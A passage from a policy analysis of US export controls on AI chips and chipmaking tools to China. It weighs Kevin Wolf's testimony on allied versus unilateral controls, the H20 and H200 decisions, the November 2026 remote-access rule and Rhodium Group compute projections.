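Wolf also asked more of allies than BIS did. He wanted them to gain legal powers to control end uses, named buyers and services, as well as listed items. A country can meet BIS's definition of equivalence by matching its list and licensing policy, even if the country's engineers keep servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories.

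### The November 2025 hearing

Wolf does not appear to have commented publicly on the December 2024 rules. His most closely related remarks are from a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee hearing on chipmaking tools and their components on 20 November 2025. The main account of them is Citizen Portal's *Experts tell House panel export-control gaps let China build chipmaking capacity* (2025), an AI-generated summary that carries a warning that it may contain mistakes, so his exact wording is uncertain.

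By that account, Wolf told the subcommittee to define "loophole" precisely and to look for measures that work without unduly harming American industry. He said the government should control an item if national security concerns justify it, and otherwise should not. He also wanted more specialists at BIS.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had helped develop the controls in government, proposed many more changes. McGuire (2025) argued in *Protecting the Foundation* that the existing controls had slowed China but still left large gaps. He wanted a countrywide ban on selling China any tool capable of advanced production, instead of trying to identify every factory that might misuse one. He also wanted to suspend the exemption for allies until their governments fully matched the American rules.

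McGuire's argument rests largely on differences between US and allied restrictions that the exemption leaves in place. American companies cannot sell any tools to advanced Chinese factories, while allied companies can still sell them less advanced ones. Allied engineers still work on site at SMIC and Huawei facilities, and McGuire thought China probably could not keep its ASML lithography machines running without them. Allied companies can also sell most components to Chinese toolmakers, including toolmakers that BIS has listed.

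Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation said Washington had denied China the most sophisticated chipmaking equipment but not "the machines that make the machines". Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025) reports that he called the result the "worst of both worlds", since American firms lost revenue while China still advanced. A control like that would fail both of Wolf's tests. Ball favoured diplomacy but was willing to consider wider use of the foreign direct product rule.

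The three differed less on the facts than on how much Washington should do before its allies agree. McGuire thought companies would find it almost impossible to design around wider US rules because American technology is so common in the supply chain. Wolf expects US-only controls to push companies into developing products without US content. McGuire is probably right for the next few years, given how many essential components only American firms make. But suspending the exemption would give ASML and Tokyo Electron a stronger reason to replace those components, which is Wolf's long-term concern.

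### What the tool sales show

About six weeks before the hearing, the House select committee on China published an investigation that found Chinese companies had legally bought nearly $40 billion of advanced chipmaking equipment. It blamed inconsistent American and allied controls, according to PYMNTS's *US Lawmakers Sound Alarm Over China’s Access to Advanced Chip Tools* (2025). MeriTalk, a technology news site, puts the figure at $38 billion in a single year and says some of the equipment came from the United States. The sales took place before the December 2024 rules could have had much effect, so they are mainly evidence about the earlier rules.

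The committee's diagnosis supports McGuire's view that allies need to match US controls. The total is less useful for deciding how far those controls should go. Legal purchases presumably include many tools for older chips, which Washington had chosen to allow, and tools that allied firms sold to factories American firms could not supply. Only the second group clearly reflects a gap between US and allied rules. Wolf's request for a definition matters here because closing that gap would stop far fewer sales than a countrywide ban would.

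Wolf's own rule of controlling an item only if security concerns justify it is hard to apply to chipmaking tools, because SemiAnalysis found that most of those used for 7-nanometre chips can plausibly also be used for 28-nanometre ones. BIS can allow such a tool for older factories and trust the buyer, or it can ban the tool everywhere and block legitimate sales. If SMIC did mislead its suppliers as SemiAnalysis described, trusting the buyer has already failed at least once, which is the best argument for McGuire's countrywide approach.

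The sales figure combines American and foreign suppliers, so it isn't enough to confirm or refute Ball's complaint about lost American revenue. The evidence for his concern about the tools' components is stronger. McGuire estimated that a Chinese factory using only domestic equipment could probably make nothing more advanced than 90-nanometre chips, a technology from 2004. Chinese toolmakers had 14 per cent of their home market in 2023. They still need foreign components to catch up, and allied suppliers remain free to sell them most of what they need.

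In a February 2026 letter, the leaders of both parties on the House Foreign Affairs Committee urged the administration to work more closely with allies on chipmaking tools (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Chairman Mast Lead Letter*, 2026). The committee advanced a set of bipartisan export control bills in April. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) reported that industry had already raised concerns about further limits on tool shipments.

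## Did the updates keep pace, by Wolf's tests and by the evidence?

In May 2024, about halfway between the two updates, Wolf gave the US-China commission his fullest answer on whether the controls were working. He warned that he was passing on "anecdotes and impressions". He thought several controls were working well, but he expected those the US had imposed alone to lose their effect over time.

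### Why controls wear out

American companies dominate the technologies that the rules cover, so Wolf considers a US-only control "almost always effective in the short term". But such a control also gives foreign companies a reason to do without American technology. If a European firm cannot sell a machine to China because it contains an American part, the firm can look for a similar part elsewhere. If US law covers the machine because of the software or tools used to make it, the firm can eventually replace those too. Once nothing American is left, the firm can sell to China again.

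Some foreign firms do not need to redesign anything, because their own governments never imposed the control. Wolf said the US end-use, end-user and US person controls, which no other country had copied, had been disruptive and would work for a while, but were "quickly becoming ineffective".

Wolf was more hopeful about the controls on chipmaking tools that Japan and the Netherlands had also restricted. He expected those shared controls to be "quite effective" at delaying advanced chip production in China, although grace periods meant they had only begun to have an effect in 2023. He thought the foreign direct product rules were also working well for now.

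Wolf said his point about US-only controls was so simple that it needed no economic data, but that is only partly true. Without allied controls, foreign firms are free to take the business, but data are needed to show how much they have taken. McGuire later testified that allied engineers still worked at advanced Chinese factories, which gives Wolf's argument some support.

The prediction about redesign is harder to apply to the December 2024 rules, which cover a listed foreign tool if it contains a chip made with American equipment. To avoid the rules, a toolmaker would need chips from a factory without such equipment. Wolf said there were none, and getting chips that way would take much longer than replacing a part. In a footnote to his testimony, he had suggested discussing a similar presumption, under which US law would cover any product containing a chip if it was going to a prohibited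 buyer or use.

### When Wolf would act alone

Critics say that calling for allied controls is just an excuse not to act. Wolf told the Commission that the opposite was true, because controls shared by the producing countries are the ones that last. He also accepted several reasons for acting alone:

- The item is used in human rights abuses, such as torture or mass surveillance. He sees a "moral imperative" to act here even if the control is less effective.
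- The United States has a unique advantage in a technology, and national security requires a control.
- The control would prevent harm to soldiers or others.
- An emerging technology needs urgent control, and officials have good reason to expect the relevant allies to follow soon.

Nvidia's lead makes AI chips an obvious candidate for the second exception, though Wolf did not name them. The last exception reflects the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets BIS impose unilateral controls on emerging technologies but requires those controls to become multilateral within three years, unless there is a good reason to keep them unilateral. BIS chose not to issue the October 2022 rule under that provision because that would have meant waiting for public comments. So the three-year deadline, which would have fallen in October 2025, presumably never applied.

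Wolf's reply explains why allied controls last longer, but not how much a few years of delay are worth. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), officials in 2022 wanted to act before Chinese companies could get H100s and while China's own chipmaking was still constrained. A newer version of this argument concerns AI systems that could build their own successors. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) describes a dispute over whether such systems would give the leading country a decisive advantage. If they would, and they could be built soon, a control that works for three years might achieve most of what Washington wants. Wolf's longer-term concern matters more if progress is more gradual.

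### What BIS can measure

In 2023 Wolf told a House subcommittee that BIS lacked the resources to properly evaluate the effectiveness of "any of its controls". Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears* quotes him saying at that hearing that many decisions rested on "gut and anecdote and partial data". A year later he said BIS lacked the resources to do so for "most" of its controls.

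The Commission asked Wolf in 2024 whether US-only controls were causing American job losses without improving security. He had the impression that they were in cases where foreign competitors could avoid US jurisdiction, but he said the real issue was that the government did not know. Companies keep the relevant figures private, so he suggested that the Commission collect them confidentially.

Wolf wanted Congress to fund a Commerce Department office similar to the one at the Treasury for sanctions. It would check whether buyers could get an item or a substitute from another country, estimate the economic effects of each control, and report regularly to Congress. This would give BIS a way to apply both of his tests.

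He also proposed a special envoy who would report to the White House and work full-time on persuading allies. To give the envoy something to offer, Wolf listed 16 ideas, including easier visas and priority for G7 membership, though he admitted that most were probably bad for other reasons. One was to require licences even for close allies until they adopted the same controls. The exemption in the December 2024 tool rules works similarly. Wolf did not think pressure would be enough, because allies have to believe that a control serves their own security.

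At the 2023 hearing, Wolf made his best-known request, for "at least a doubling" of the BIS budget, and said Congress might even consider quadrupling the bureau's resources. In 2024 he asked for a "massive increase" without giving a multiple, and said the export control staff was not much larger than when he had worked there.

The Trump administration later asked for more money too, requesting $303 million for fiscal 2026, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Witnesses at the November 2025 House hearing were still citing staff shortages, according to Medill on the Hill. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) says that from the start of 2025 to mid-2026 the agency had significant staff turnover, handled licence applications more slowly and engaged less with the public, partly because of a long government shutdown. When the administration tightened the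 chip rules in November 2026, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, according to BIS's own press release (2026).

### How long the gaps lasted

The updates can be timed by how long Chinese companies had access to computing that Washington later decided to restrict.

| Gap | Starting point | Government response | Time | Main reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
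| A800 and H800 | October 2022 rule | New test in force, November 2023 | 13 months | How BIS wrote the rule |
| H20 | New test in force, November 2023 | Licence requirement, April 2025 | 17 months | How BIS wrote the rule, then a decision not to change it |
| Chips rented abroad | BIS request for comments, October 2023 | Remote-access rule, November 2026 | 37 months | Missing rule, then a change of policy |
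| Chips sold to Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries | Enforcement announcement, May 2025 | BIS guidance, May 2026 | About 12 months | Uncertainty after a change of policy |

Wolf's argument about allies does not explain these delays very well. The A800 and H20 were American chips that Nvidia designed to fit American rules, so matching Dutch or Japanese controls would not have stopped them. His complaint about resources is more relevant, since an agency with more engineers might have found the weaknesses sooner.

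### From the H20 to the H200

BIS had early warning about the H20, because Patel and colleagues reported on Nvidia's samples eight days before the new test took effect. For the first few months, the delay was largely a drafting problem, because the rule left out memory bandwidth. By December 2024 BIS was restricting high-bandwidth memory, but not the memory in the H20, so leaving the chip unrestricted looks more like a choice. In April 2025, sixteen months after Commerce Secretary Raimondo's warning to chip designers, Nvidia disclosed that it needed a licence to sell the chip in China (Fortune, 2025).

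The restriction lasted about three months. In July 2025 the administration said it would approve H20 sales. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that Huawei and other Chinese companies already had an equivalent chip. In August, President Trump said he had negotiated for Nvidia to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025), some BIS staff learned of the arrangement from the news. Thea Kendler, a successor to Wolf at Commerce, noted that the law bars charging a fee in connection with a licence.

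The article quotes Kendler and several other former officials but not Wolf. His 2024 testimony offers a standard for judging the episode, though. He said that anyone who dislikes a licensing decision should try to change the policy in the regulations, and do so transparently. He also argued that involving four departments protects licensing from outside pressure on any one of them. That protection works only if the departments make the decision, but Trump himself negotiated with Nvidia's chief executive.

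The payment also makes it harder for Wolf to convince foreign audiences that the controls are about security. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat on the House China committee, said the arrangement signalled that security principles were "negotiable for the right fee".

The next change went further but followed a more regular process. On 13 January 2026, BIS moved the Nvidia H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The H200 has the same computing power as the H100, more than six times that of the H20. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to US customers. Buyers must screen their remote users, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

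These decisions don't show that the 2023 test failed to keep up, because the H200 was far above the limits and the administration chose to consider sales anyway. At first the choice had little effect. A Commerce official told Congress on 24 February that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). About two months later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the same and blamed Beijing for not letting companies buy them, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Secretary says Nvidia still hasn't sold any H200 AI GPUs*.

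### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that rents time on a chip in Malaysia does not export, re-export or transfer anything, because the chip stays there. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on cloud access when it published the October 2023 chip rule, but did not restrict it then.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that would have given officials more say over which foreign data centres could get them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The delay therefore came first from the lack of a rule and then, for much of the last 18 months, from a change of policy.

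BIS eventually addressed the problem by controlling chip sales according to who will later use the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries, or to their subsidiaries. The limit is a combined total processing performance of 12 million, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 each. Operators cannot avoid it by dividing the chips between linked sites. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after buying the chips.

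BIS filed the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rental arrangements "contestable".

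Enforcement was also a problem. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was suspected of selling Chinese companies access to American AI chips. Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and for months delayed adding Megaspeed to the Entity List. Commerce added the company and six others in Southeast Asia on 23 November. If those reports are right, the delay had little to do with the missing cloud rule, because BIS could already use the Entity List.

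### Foreign subsidiaries

The October 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries became uncertain when the administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which had restated parts of the older policy. In *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that officials worried Chinese companies had bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries.

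On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance saying the 2023 requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says this closed an ambiguity the rollback had created. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* says the requirement had remained fully in force. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials disagreed about whether there had been a gap.

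Tech Times puts the possible gap at 18 months, which seems too long. The guidance came about 12 months after the May 2025 announcement and less than 17 months after the AI Diffusion Rule itself. Wolf's testimony supports the view that the 2023 rule covered subsidiaries, but he gave it a year before the announcement that caused the confusion. Either way, the original wording of the 2023 rule was not the main problem.

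BIS had also extended some end-user restrictions to affiliates of listed organisations, but in November 2025 it suspended that rule for a year (BIS, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025).

### How far behind is China?

Rhodium Group estimates that under current policies the United States would have about six times as much AI computing in 2027 as Chinese companies could use. Strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, along with an end to H200 licences, would raise that to 12 times. If the American total is about the same in both cases, the doubling implies that about half the computing Chinese companies could use in 2027 under current policies would come through channels that Washington could close.

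The projected lead is large, but the controls may not explain all of it, since American companies have also invested heavily in data centres. The amount of Chinese computing that depends on American chips is better evidence about the rules. It suggests that Chinese companies still find American chips hard to replace, and that the restrictions have left them plenty of ways to get them.

Huawei also shows signs of becoming a serious alternative. The foreign memory that it and other Chinese companies have stockpiled could supply more than a million Ascend processors. Bessent's claim that China already had an equivalent to the H20 is weaker evidence, because he was defending a decision to allow sales and the H20 was a deliberately weakened chip.

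Beijing's reluctance to allow H200 imports could mean that it considers Chinese chips good enough, or that it will accept worse ones for now to build up its own industry. Nvidia said Chinese companies had ordered H200s, so at least some buyers still wanted them. Some people at Wolf's overseas talks had told him that the publicity around US policy was speeding up China's efforts to replace American technology. Lutnick's account fits that complaint, although China had been trying to build up its chip industry long before 2022.

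Rhodium Group expects China's own chip production to matter more by 2030. If production grows slowly, the American lead would be 17-fold under strict enforcement and fivefold under a more permissive policy that lets Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers. If it grows quickly, the lead would be fivefold under strict enforcement and threefold under the permissive policy. Strict chip controls would therefore achieve much less if Chinese factories succeeded. Their success depends heavily on chipmaking tools, where allied suppliers are essential and Wolf's case for shared controls is strongest.
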